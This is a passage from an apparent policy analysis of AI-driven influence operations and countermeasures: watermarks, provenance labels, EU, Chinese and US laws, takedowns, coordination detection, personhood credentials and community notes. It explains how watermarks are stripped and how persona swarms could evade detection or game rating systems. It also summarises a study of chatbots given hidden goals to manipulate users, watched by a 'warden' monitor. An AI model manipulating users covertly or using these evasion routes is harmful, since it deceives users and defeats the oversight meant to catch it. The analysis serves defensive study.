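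A restriction could also leave the public knowing much less about these operations. The Iranian operators, for example, would not have revealed their employers to Anthropic if they had used an open-weight model on their own computers.

A restriction on commercial models stops more influence operations than the companies would have if the share that would give up is larger than the share the companies would have detected and stopped. Suppose a restriction would shut out 100 operations, of which 80 would switch to open-weight models and 20 would give up. The restriction makes things worse if the companies would otherwise have stopped 30 of the 100, but better if they would have stopped only 10.

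Nobody knows either share. The comparison also makes the companies look more effective than they are, because a banned operator can open a new account or switch to another model. But exposure has benefits that a simple count leaves out. When Anthropic or OpenAI identifies an operation, it can warn social media platforms about the fake accounts and tell the public who was behind them. Even if an operation moved to an open-weight model, outsiders could still spot signs of coordination in what it published.

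### What defenders of restriction can reply

Restrictions can be useful even if some people get around them. Setting up an open-weight model takes time and some skill, and a person who writes tweets in batches of 50 may not bother. This is a reasonable argument for inexpensive measures such as identity checks and limits on the number of accounts. It is less persuasive for states and professional firms, which can spread the effort of switching over millions of posts. Even small operators can avoid most of the difficulty by renting an open-weight model from a hosting company, unless that company applies the same checks.

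Defenders of restrictions can also argue that the best models matter most, so keeping operators a year behind would be worthwhile even if they could still use older ones. The evidence for this is mixed. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, a hundredfold increase in computing made open models only about 3 points more persuasive, so a year's delay would not achieve much for text alone. It might achieve more against swarms, which need models that can plan, coordinate and work for months without supervision. If those abilities make influence operations much more effective, a delay would give platforms time to prepare. The delay might be short, since two recent graduates copied GPT-2 within six months. Today's largest models cost far more to train, however, so a similar pair could not copy them.

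The case for restriction is strongest where an AI company might itself run the influence operation. A company that secretly instructed its chatbot to favour a candidate or policy could reach all its users at almost no cost. The substitution problem mostly doesn't apply, because the company's power comes from its existing users, and it would lose that power by leaving the market to avoid the rule. A regulator also knows where to find the company. Unlike a halt to deployment, a ban on hidden political steering would take nothing useful away from ordinary users.

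Velez and colleagues' results suggest that occasional hidden remarks do little, at least on a single subject, and that regulators should worry more about slanted answers to direct questions.

The EU's ban on manipulation might not cover either practice. A regulator would have to prove that the steering had appreciably weakened people's ability to make an informed decision and was likely to cause significant harm. That would be difficult if the average effect was as small as in those experiments. Forbidding the hidden instruction itself, whatever its effect, would be easier, since an inspector with access to the company's instructions could check for it without running an experiment on voters. But if the company had trained the slant into the model, no written instruction would exist, and the inspector would have to compare the chatbot's answers across many political questions.

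## Labels, disclosure rules and records of origin

Disclosure rules allow AI models to be sold but require people to reveal when they use them. Lawmakers and companies rely on three tools: notices to people that they are talking to a machine, labels on pictures and text made by AI, and records of origin that let software check where a file came from.

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does little to protect them from open persuasion. Participants in the American election experiment knew that an AI would try to persuade them, and it still changed their views. A notice that the assistant is an AI also doesn't reveal a hidden slant. Participants in the study by Velez and colleagues knew their assistant was an AI, but not that it had instructions to argue about basic income. A notice would matter more for fake personas, such as the Zurich team's Reddit accounts. But only the people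 running a persona can add one, and the Zurich team broke a forum rule that required it.

### Signed metadata

The main standard for records of origin comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. It works in four steps:

1. A camera, editing program or AI image generator writes a record of how it made the file.
2. It adds a hash, a short code calculated from the picture, which no longer matches if anyone alters the picture.
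3. It signs the record with a secret key, which outsiders can't imitate.
4. A platform's software checks the signature and recalculates the hash. If both match, the record is genuine and nobody has changed the picture since.

An editing program that supports the standard can add its own signed entry, so the file carries its history.

Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, note that Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn have adopted the C2PA standard, but that a screenshot removes the record. Platforms that don't support the standard may also strip the record when someone uploads a file. OpenAI attaches C2PA records to ChatGPT's images, so the Chinese operators' comic strips about data centres presumably had them at first, but any copy made from a screenshot would not have.

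A missing record therefore proves nothing, and the standard is more useful to people who want to be believed than to people trying to detect fakes. A newspaper can sign a genuine photograph, which makes it harder for a politician to claim the liar's dividend by calling it fake. Ferrara argues that courts and other institutions need such records more than software that guesses whether a file is fake. But a signature shows who or what produced a file, not whether someone staged the scene or wrote a false caption. If audiences come to expect signatures, they may also distrust real footage from witnesses whose phones can't sign it or who removed the record to protect themselves.

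### Statistical watermarks

Plain text cannot carry a signed record, so companies hide a pattern in the choice of words. According to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Adding Invisible Watermarks to Claude-Generated Text* (2026), Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, Google DeepMind's method. When a language model chooses the next word, several would often fit equally well. In a simplified version of the method, a secret key divides those words into favoured and unfavoured halves, anew at each step. The model then picks favoured words a little more often than chance, and a detector with the key counts them.

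Suppose an article contains 200 such choices. A human writer, who doesn't know the key, will use about 100 favoured words. If the model picks favoured words 65 per cent of the time, its article will contain about 130, and fewer than one in 50,000 human articles would reach that count. A short post with only 20 choices would contain about 13 favoured words, and 13 per cent of human posts would reach that count by chance. Watermarks therefore work much better on the French agency's articles than on single tweets. An investigator who suspected an account could, however, pool ten of its posts to get 200 choices.

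Editing weakens the pattern. If somebody rewrites half the article, the expected count falls to 115, which about 2 per cent of human articles would also reach. Raschka, an AI researcher, notes that rephrasing the text with a model that adds no watermark can remove the pattern, though so many changes might make the writing worse. Open-weight models are a bigger problem because the watermark depends on the software that picks each word, and operators who run a model on their own computers can switch that step off.

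A watermark also does not show whether a text is deceptive. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude only to tidy or translate their own drafts could produce watermarked documents. Masnick (2026), in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, argues that such marks will mostly burden people who use AI properly. That is a good reason not to treat a watermark as evidence of wrongdoing. A watermark can still help an investigator who has other grounds for suspicion, for example by showing that one company's model wrote the articles on 70 supposedly independent news sites.

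### Whether labels change minds

Even perfect detection of AI content would achieve little if people ignored the labels. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written argument about one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and did not tell the rest who wrote it.

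The arguments moved people by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. The AI label changed this by only 0.11 points compared with no label (95 per cent interval −1.73 to 1.96), even though almost 95 per cent of people who saw the label believed it. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the argument was or whether they would share it.

The label's wording may have made the AI more persuasive, since "expert AI model" sounds like praise. The researchers had also corrected the factual errors, and the data date from 2024. A plain label on a careless argument might have a larger effect. Still, the result fits experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories about equally well whether or not they knew they were talking to an AI.

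Labels have a clearer effect on fake pictures. *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 7,579 Americans saw posts with misleading AI-generated images.

| Label | Change in belief (standard deviations) | Change in willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated", first experiment | −0.14 | −0.04, not significant |
| "Manipulated", first experiment | −0.27 | Significant fall |
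| "False", first experiment | −0.23 | Significant fall |
| AI-generated and "could mislead people", second experiment | −0.34 | Small fall at most |

The difference between text and pictures makes sense, because a picture of an explosion is evidence only if a camera took it. Learning that AI made the picture removes the reason to believe it, whereas learning who wrote an argument for paying student athletes doesn't make the argument better or worse. Labels should therefore help more with fake war footage than with persuasive text or chatbots. The labels that reduced sharing in the first experiment warned of manipulation or falsehood, and somebody has to check a post before a platform can honestly call it false.

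A deepfake can still influence viewers who have been explicitly warned that it is fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake of a fictional official admitting to taking a bribe. Participants rated his guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty). In one experiment, the average rating was 2.14 without a warning and 0.62 when a warning identified the video as a deepfake. People who saw a version with the confession drowned out averaged −0.29. The warning therefore removed a little under two-thirds of the video's effect.

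Some participants who believed the warning still relied on the confession. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that these participants may have treated it as part of the fictional story. Each group also had only about 40 people. But Spearing, Norgard and colleagues found the same pattern in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), with 1,250 British participants and a fake witness who accused a politician of a hit-and-run.

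### Doubts about true and unlabelled content

Labels can also change what people think of other content they see. Höltervennhoff and colleagues showed 1,354 Europeans and Americans 24 social media posts that combined true or false claims with real or AI-generated images. Participants correctly rejected 84.9 per cent of false claims with AI images when the image had a label and 82.1 per cent when it did not.

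Alongside that gain, people in the groups with labels became more likely to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs and less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images. They seem to have read the label as a hint about whether the claim was true. They scored 0.41 on a standard measure of how well people tell true claims from false ones, compared with 0.47 for people who saw no labels. The difference is small and only just statistically significant, and about half of the people in the groups with labels saw some that were deliberately wrong. Still, the result does not support the hope that labels make people better judges of what is true. An operator who puts a false caption on an old war photograph could benefit from a system that labels only AI images.

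Researchers call the extra trust in unlabelled posts the implied truth effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that the effect persists even after researchers explain how the labels work. The paper also describes an experiment in which calling an Airbnb profile AI-written lowered trust only when people thought they were seeing a mix of human and AI profiles. Social media feeds mix human and AI posts, so experiments that show each person one message may underestimate how much labels affect trust.

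A false label can discredit real evidence. When Clark and Lewandowsky told people that a genuine video of a bribery confession was a deepfake, the average guilt rating fell from 2.18 to 1.29. Even a general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered it to 1.49. Anyone who can get a platform to mislabel a genuine recording could therefore protect the person in it.

Honest users also have a reason to hide their use of AI. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI, whether or not the disclosure was required. A local newspaper that discloses its use of AI translation may therefore lose trust that a fake newsroom keeps by hiding its use of AI.

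### European and Chinese rules

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has imposed several duties:

- Companies must design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI.
- Companies whose systems generate text, images, audio or video must add marks that software can read.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to publish deepfakes, or text that informs the public about matters of public interest, must label it.

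The EU postponed other parts of the Act in July 2026, but Cobalt, a law firm, notes that these duties kept their August date. Systems already on sale, however, had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic has signed it, and Axios reports that the company applies its marks worldwide.

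The labelling duty has a large exception for text that a person has genuinely reviewed and that someone takes legal responsibility for publishing, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains. Musser expected most propagandists to keep a human reviewer anyway, but operators who want to stay hidden won't want to put a real name on the publication.

If the French agency ran its false newsrooms today, it would probably have to label them or document its reviews. French authorities could fine it for a missing label without proving that the articles had harmed anyone, which makes this rule easier to enforce than the EU's ban on manipulative systems. But they would first have to find out who ran the sites, which Anthropic did partly through its own logs. Like the ban, the rule would have little effect on operators outside Europe.

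The marking duty is more promising because it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. New Claude models add a watermark no matter who uses them. Investigators could use the watermark to connect articles on seemingly unrelated sites, provided Anthropic offers a detector and the operator hasn't rewritten the text or switched to an open-weight model.

China's labelling rules, which took effect in September 2025, require AI services to add visible labels and hidden marks in the file. Platforms must look for those marks and warn users about content that appears to be AI-made. The rules also forbid people to remove labels maliciously. These requirements would help Chinese readers on Chinese platforms, but they would not have affected the ChatGPT users who posed as Americans on foreign platforms. A government that sponsors covert campaigns also has little reason to punish its own contractors for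 omitting labels.

### California's disclosure laws

California's AI Transparency Act, which also took effect in August 2026, applies to image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. Developers must build a hidden record of origin into the output, let users add a visible label and provide a free detection tool. From January 2027, large platforms must also show users any record of origin they find. The law would have made some of the fake footage of the Iran war easier to check if the people who made it had used a covered generator and left the record intact. The law doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't have applied to the French network's articles.

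Since 2019, California law has prohibited using a bot to mislead people in the state about the bot's artificial identity in order to deceive them into buying something or to influence their vote. An AI swarm that argued for a candidate could break this law, but a prosecutor would have to identify the operator and prove the intent to deceive. Personas that complained about electricity bills without mentioning an election might not be covered.

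### Deepfake laws and free speech

Several American states have gone further and restricted deceptive political deepfakes. California's AB 2839 covered fake audio and video of candidates that was likely to harm their chances, as well as some fakes about election officials and voting equipment. It allowed satire only with a disclaimer. Christopher Kohls challenged the law after making a parody advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, and a federal judge struck it down in August 2025.

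In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California agreed that the state had a compelling interest in fair elections but ruled that AB 2839 restricted more speech than necessary. Judge John Mendez objected that the law punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, and that it treated ordinary speakers more harshly than candidates and broadcasters. California compared the law to existing rules against fraud and defamation. Mendez replied that fraud requires someone to be harmed by relying on the lie, while AB 2839 required only a likelihood of harm. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a case page by Kohls's lawyers, reports that he also found that a compulsory disclaimer would "kill the joke" and that the state should have relied on fact-checking and replies.

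A second Californian law, AB 2655, required large platforms to remove user-reported fakes of candidates. Mendez struck it down too, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. California has appealed, and both sides had filed their main arguments by March 2026.

Courts in other states have reached different results, partly for procedural reasons:

| State | What the law restricts | Position after the latest ruling |
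|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | Recklessly spreading deceptive media that could harm a candidate or change votes | A judge struck it down in January 2026 |
| Montana | AI-made campaign material that misrepresents a candidate, unless it carries a disclaimer | In September 2026 a judge blocked enforcement against one campaign group and its organiser |
| Minnesota | Deepfakes meant to influence an election | Still enforceable in February 2026, because a challenger had waited 16 months to seek an emergency order |

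The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, brought the Hawaii case, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). In Montana, the group had feared prosecution over its planned advertisements, Lutey reports in *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law* (2026). The Minnesota ruling, described in Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026), didn't decide whether the ban is constitutional. Shapanka points out in *What State AI Election Laws Mean For The 2026 Midterms* that there are no federal rules on AI in elections to fill the gaps.

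The satirists, politicians, platforms and campaigners who challenged these laws all speak publicly and can be identified and taken to court. A covert operator overseas would not bother to sue. The laws therefore burden open speakers most. They also would have missed most of the operations that AI companies have exposed, which relied on text, fake personas and false news sites rather than deepfakes of American candidates. A narrower law against fake recordings that give voters the wrong polling date might survive in court more easily, because it would protect voting rather than a candidate's reputation.

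### Political advertising

EU rules on political advertising, in force since October 2025, apply whether or not AI made the message and focus on who paid for it. A political advertisement must carry a label and a notice that discloses the sponsor, the amount spent and any targeting. Sponsors from outside the EU can't buy political advertisements in the three months before an election. Advertisers can target people online only with personal data that those people provided and agreed to let them use for this purpose. The notices make public some of what audiences could not see about targeted advertisements, which partly answers Milano and colleagues' worry that nobody can compare them.

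Requiring agencies to identify their clients suits influence for hire better than an AI label does, because such firms sell the ability to hide who is paying. If clients paid the French agency to influence an election or a law, the agency would have to identify them. An agency willing to invent reporters might also invent a sponsor, but the false declaration would give prosecutors a specific offence to prove.

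The rules have less effect on fake accounts that post for free, because no platform takes payment or asks who the sponsor is. Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU when the rules took effect. That removed one option for operators like those in the data-centre case, who planned to combine ordinary Facebook posts with paid advertising. Honest parties and campaigners lost the same option, and they can't use fake accounts to replace it.

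## Takedowns, platform defences and help for readers

A takedown removes the accounts that an influence operation depends on. AI companies close the accounts that operators use to write their material, and social media platforms close the ones that post it. Unlike a label, a takedown doesn't need the operator's cooperation.

### From a tip to a ban

In the Kenyan operation, for example, OpenAI noticed what looked like a repeat offender on ChatGPT and told Anthropic, whose investigators then searched for coordinated Kenyan political content among Claude's users. They found one account, whose user supplied the subjects, talking points and hashtags for tweets that Claude wrote. Some tweets praised the energy minister, Opiyo Wandayi, for stopping a rise in electricity prices. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was breaking apart before the 2027 election.

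Anthropic found a cluster of fake accounts on X promoting Wandayi, a minister. Praising a minister is ordinary politics, but these accounts disguised one person's posts as spontaneous public comment. Anthropic saw no sign that the campaign had reached real people and rated it Category One. It then closed the user's account and built automated checks for the same pattern of requests. It never established who the person was or who, if anyone, had paid for the posts.

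Without the tip, someone OpenAI had caught could have carried on with Claude until Anthropic found the account independently.

### Operators who return

Bans often fail to end an operation. After OpenAI banned a network posting in favour of Rwanda's ruling party in 2024, new accounts produced similar material and OpenAI banned those too, according to its *Rwandan election content* (2024). The network posted thousands of tweets, but the investigators found none with ten or more likes, replies or shares.

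OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that the people behind Newstop Africa also came back, returning to ChatGPT after the company exposed them in October 2024. They kept using the same fake news brands, but made far fewer images than before and added short videos, partly with other companies' tools. One video got 63,300 views, but OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had re-shared the YouTube videos or that the media had cited them.

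A ban may not delay an operation that can use other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

Losing an AI account is also cheap. At the midpoint of Musser's range, each detection costs an operator $6.84. If Anthropic had caught the Bangladeshi operator's 29 accounts one at a time, the bans would have cost the operator about $200. Losing a popular social media account probably hurts more. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and thought the popularity of the accounts that posted them was a main reason. An AI company's ban disrupts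 content production, while a platform that removes an established account reduces distribution and reach, where most of these operations already struggle.

### Who should decide

These decisions give private companies a lot of political power. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, objects that AI companies make "value judgments at societal scale without any kind of democratic or deliberative oversight" (WDBO, *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, 2026).

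Thickstun's objection covers all kinds of misuse, but it applies well to political speech. The Iranian exiles whose network Anthropic closed oppose a government that imprisons its critics, so they have a good reason to hide their identities. They had also impersonated a real activist, which makes the ban easy to defend. A ban would be harder to defend if the exiles had only used false names, and the same company would write the rule, judge the evidence and carry out the ban.

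Governments could do some of this work under the supervision of elected politicians. The United States had several units that tracked or countered foreign influence, but the Trump administration closed or shrank them in 2025, as CNN (2026) and ProPublica describe.

| Unit | What it did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force | About 30 people tracked foreign operations and passed intelligence to social media platforms | Dissolved in February 2025 |
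| State Department's Global Engagement Center | Countered foreign propaganda | Formally closed in April 2025, after Congress let its funding expire |
| Foreign Malign Influence Center, under the Director of National Intelligence | Warned the public about foreign operations | Scaled back from August 2025, with its duties moved elsewhere |
| Election staff at CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Passed intelligence to local election offices and helped them resist hackers | Work paused in 2025, and all the specialists eventually fired or transferred |

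Just Security's *What Just Happened?* points out that the law forbids formally closing the Foreign Malign Influence Center before 2028. The Brennan Center thinks spreading the influence center's duties across other offices has fragmented the work.

The administration accused these programmes of censoring Americans and interfering in domestic politics, and called the Foreign Malign Influence Center redundant. The censorship complaint has some basis in CISA's case, because the agency used to alert platforms to posts with false information about voting. According to CNN, election officials from both parties had urged it to do so. Even so, a government could easily abuse the practice of flagging its citizens' posts to platforms.

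The censorship complaint is much weaker against public warnings. Before the 2024 election, the Foreign Malign Influence Center warned Americans about a Russian video that falsely showed someone destroying postal ballots in Pennsylvania. Just Security notes that the centre did not recommend censoring anything. The administration could have ended the contacts with platforms and kept the warnings.

In September 2026 the head of the Pentagon told military cyber and intelligence agencies to prioritise election defence (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*). But the following month officials still described weaker cooperation with states and companies (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*). Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) relays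 a New York Times report that CISA, which had previously run an election-day war room for state and local officials, would be largely absent on election day.

None of this shows that more propaganda reached American voters, and the old system had limits too. CNN reports that military hackers attacked at least two Russian propaganda companies before the 2024 election. One source said the attacks slowed the companies down, but they kept producing material until election day.

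The European Union has moved in the opposite direction. In November 2025 the European Commission presented the European Democracy Shield, a plan that supports a network of independent fact-checkers and includes a European Centre for Democratic Resilience, where EU institutions and national governments can share warnings about foreign interference. Governments choose whether to take part in the centre, so its value depends on what they are willing to share. The EU's stronger powers come from an older law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections. Platforms that don't comply can be fined up to 6 per cent of their worldwide turnover.

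Public agencies can also check what companies report. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and independent researchers found that Newstop Africa's apparent partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. The operators seem to have exploited technical flaws to put their material on those sites without the owners' knowledge. OpenAI therefore lowered its rating of the operation from Three to Two.

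### Detecting coordination from behaviour

Platforms look for coordination mainly in what accounts do, not in what they post. Pacheco and colleagues (2021) set out a general method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*:

1. Choose a kind of behaviour, such as sharing the same links or posting at the same moments.
2. Measure how similar each pair of accounts is.
3. Keep only the pairs whose similarity is too high to be a likely coincidence.
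4. Look for clusters among the accounts that remain, and have people check them.

The French agency's network left many such traces. The agency registered its domains within ten weeks and ran the sites on shared infrastructure, and most of the fake commenting accounts were created in June and July 2025. OpenAI linked two Chinese campaigns partly because accounts from both quoted the same post on X within a few hours. These accounts were all at most a few months old and had few or no followers.

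Timing can be strong evidence of coordination. Suppose a million accounts each share the same five links on five different days, at random times. The chance that two particular accounts share one link within three minutes of each other is about 6 ÷ 1,440, or 0.4 per cent, and the chance that they do so for all five is about one in 800 billion. A million accounts make about 500 billion pairs, so on average fewer than one pair would match all five times by coincidence. A cluster of 50 accounts that did so would almost certainly be coordinated.

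Now suppose the platform has only three links to go on. About 36,000 innocent pairs would match by coincidence. (Real accounts would match even more often, because people react to the same news at the same time.)

AI personas that adapt to their surroundings leave fewer of these coincidences. If each persona has its own interests, wording and daily routine, the platform must either miss most of them or lower its detection threshold and accuse more real fans, activists and friends who act together.

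Some evidence is harder to remove. The personas eventually have to push the same message, and a short post can make one point in only so many ways. OpenAI noticed this in Rwanda, where thousands of AI-written variations had a "family resemblance". Platforms can also see which devices and connections accounts use, though outside researchers usually can't. Behavioural detection examines how accounts spread content, so it can't help when an operation reaches people through a radio station or a chatbot.

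### Personhood credentials

Platforms could instead ask each account to prove that a distinct person stands behind it. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a way to do this without revealing who the person is, in *Personhood credentials* (2024). In simplified form, it works like this:

1. A person goes to an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that the person is real and has not already received a credential.
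2. The person's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the issuer adds the public key to a list of valid ones.
3. When a website asks for proof, the phone produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that its key is on the list without revealing which one it is.
4. The phone also gives the website a code that stays the same on every visit but differs from the code it gives to other websites.

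The code lets a platform limit each person to, say, two accounts. Because a person's code is different on each platform, two platforms can't compare codes to tell that they share a user, and the issuer can't see where people use their credentials.

Under that limit, the Malaysian platform would have needed about 500 people's credentials to run its 1,000 accounts. It could have paid people for their credentials, so the system would make fake crowds more expensive but not impossible. If five issuers each gave everyone a credential and the site hosting the accounts accepted them all, 100 people would be enough. A credential also doesn't show that a person wrote the posts, since its owner can let an AI system run the account.

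The privacy objection mostly concerns the first step, because the issuer must be able to recognise people who apply twice. World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, scans people's irises for this purpose. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the biometric data it had collected there. Dissidents may also doubt, with reason, that a credential from their own government is anonymous.

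Credentials can also exclude people. The World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity, and a hostile government could refuse credentials to its opponents. Platforms could make credentials optional, but other users might then not trust or see posts from people without them. Adler and colleagues discuss many of these problems, but they propose credentials without testing whether these would reduce influence operations.

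### Teaching people to recognise manipulation

Other defences act on the fourth link, where a message changes a belief, by helping the people who see the message. Inoculation shows people a weakened example of a manipulative technique and explains it before they meet the real thing. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) made short videos about techniques such as scapegoating and emotional language. They ran six controlled experiments and then showed two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube.

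Within about a day of showing the advertisements, YouTube asked some viewers and a control group that had not seen them to identify the technique in a headline. About 22,600 people answered, and those who had seen the advertisements did better by about 5 percentage points on average. The effect was small, but the advertisements cost only a few cents per view. The test measured whether people could identify a technique, not whether they believed or shared fewer false stories.

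The effects of inoculation can fade quickly. Maertens and colleagues (2021) studied an online game in which players pose as someone spreading fake news. The benefit lasted at least three months when the researchers retested players regularly, which probably served as a reminder. Without the retests, the benefit was no longer detectable after two months.

Training can also make people more suspicious of everything. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on inoculation games and found that players had mostly become more willing to call any item false, and no better at telling true from false.

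Media literacy lessons teach general habits, such as checking who published a story. Guess, Lerner and colleagues (2020) tested a list of tips that Facebook had shown its users. Reading the tips widened the gap between people's accuracy ratings for mainstream and false headlines by 26.5 per cent among Americans and by 17.5 per cent in a highly educated online sample in India. Several weeks later, the effect was smaller but still detectable among the Americans, and no longer detectable in the Indian online sample. The tips had no detectable effect in a mostly rural part of northern India.

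These studies all predate the wide use of chatbots. Some of the habits should still help, since checking a source would expose an invented newsroom however well AI writes its articles. But the chatbots in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments persuaded people mainly with large numbers of factual claims, so someone trained to notice scapegoating and emotional language might find nothing wrong with the chatbots' messages.

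### Crowd-written notes

On X, volunteers can write a note that corrects a post or adds context to it. Other volunteers rate the note, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful. This rule is meant to stop one political side from controlling the notes.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) studied about 40,000 posts for which somebody had proposed a note, comparing those that received a public note with similar posts that did not. Once a note appeared, reposts fell by about 46 per cent and likes by about 44 per cent, relative to the levels expected without it. Over a post's whole life, however, reposts fell by only about 12 per cent, which implies that roughly three-quarters of the reposts happened before the note appeared (0.46 × 0.25 = 0.12).

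The comparison was not randomised, so posts that received notes may have differed in other ways. Notes mainly affect how far a post spreads. They stay attached to the post, but the study did not measure what readers believed after seeing them.

AI could speed up the writing of notes. X began letting AI systems submit notes in 2025 but left the ratings to people. In *Supernotes*, De, Bakker and colleagues (2024) had a language model combine several volunteers' notes into one and used a second model to predict which version people with different views would find helpful. Participants preferred the result to the best existing note about 75 per cent of the time. The experiment measured preferences, so it doesn't show how much sooner such notes would appear or whether they would change more minds.

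Operators could also manipulate the ratings. A swarm of personas could spend months rating notes as ordinary conservatives and liberals would, then all rate a false note as helpful. The system would count this as agreement between opponents. Personhood credentials could make the attack much harder by limiting each person to one rating account, so notes may be one of the better uses for them.

### AI wardens

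Nobody can attach a public note to a private chatbot conversation. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested a "warden", a second AI model that reads the conversation and privately warns the user if it detects signs of manipulation. The warden can't block messages or see the chatbot's hidden reasoning.

In the experiment, 120 people each made four decisions with help from a chatbot: whom to hire, where to invest, which business strategy to recommend and which files to share with a coding assistant. In two of the four, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as steering the user to a fund with a high fee. Half of the experimental conditions included a warden, a model that monitored the chatbot and was older and weaker than it.

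The manipulative chatbots got the decision they wanted 65.4 per cent of the time without a warden and 30.4 per cent of the time with one. The reduction was between 38 and 45 percentage points for three of the decisions, but only 19 points for hiring, where it was not statistically significant. Giving the chatbot a profile of the user's personality and knowledge made no significant difference, much as in the experiments on political persuasion.

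The warden also raised false alarms. In the hiring task, for example, it sometimes flagged an ordinary discussion of two candidates' strengths as an attempt to steer the user. When the chatbot was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often than people without one.

These false alarms matter a lot if manipulation is rare. Suppose one conversation in 100 is manipulative and the experiment's averages apply to all of them. Per 100 conversations, a warden would prevent about 0.35 bad decisions (1 × 0.35) and cause about 8.5 (99 × 0.086). If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the warden does more good than harm only when at least a fifth of conversations are manipulative. This calculation somewhat overstates the harm from false alarms, because many people who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder offered it the specific files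 instead. Still, such a warden seems better suited to conversations with unfamiliar sales chatbots or strangers online than to everyday questions.

Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations, with AI models playing the users. Wardens cut the manipulative models' success rate from 34.7 to 12.3 per cent, and they helped even when they were much weaker than the model they were watching. This is encouraging for people who can't afford the best models, although simulated users may respond to warnings differently from real ones.

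Wardens intervene at the last two links, when a person changes a belief and acts on it. The experiment measured decisions during the conversation or at its end, so it can't show whether people become better at noticing manipulation or start to ignore the warnings after a few weeks. None of the four decisions was political. A warden might miss the slant in an answer about a candidate without the information that a balanced answer would have included. A warden would also need to come from a different company to protect users against an assistant that its own maker had slanted, and that company could then read everything the users typed.
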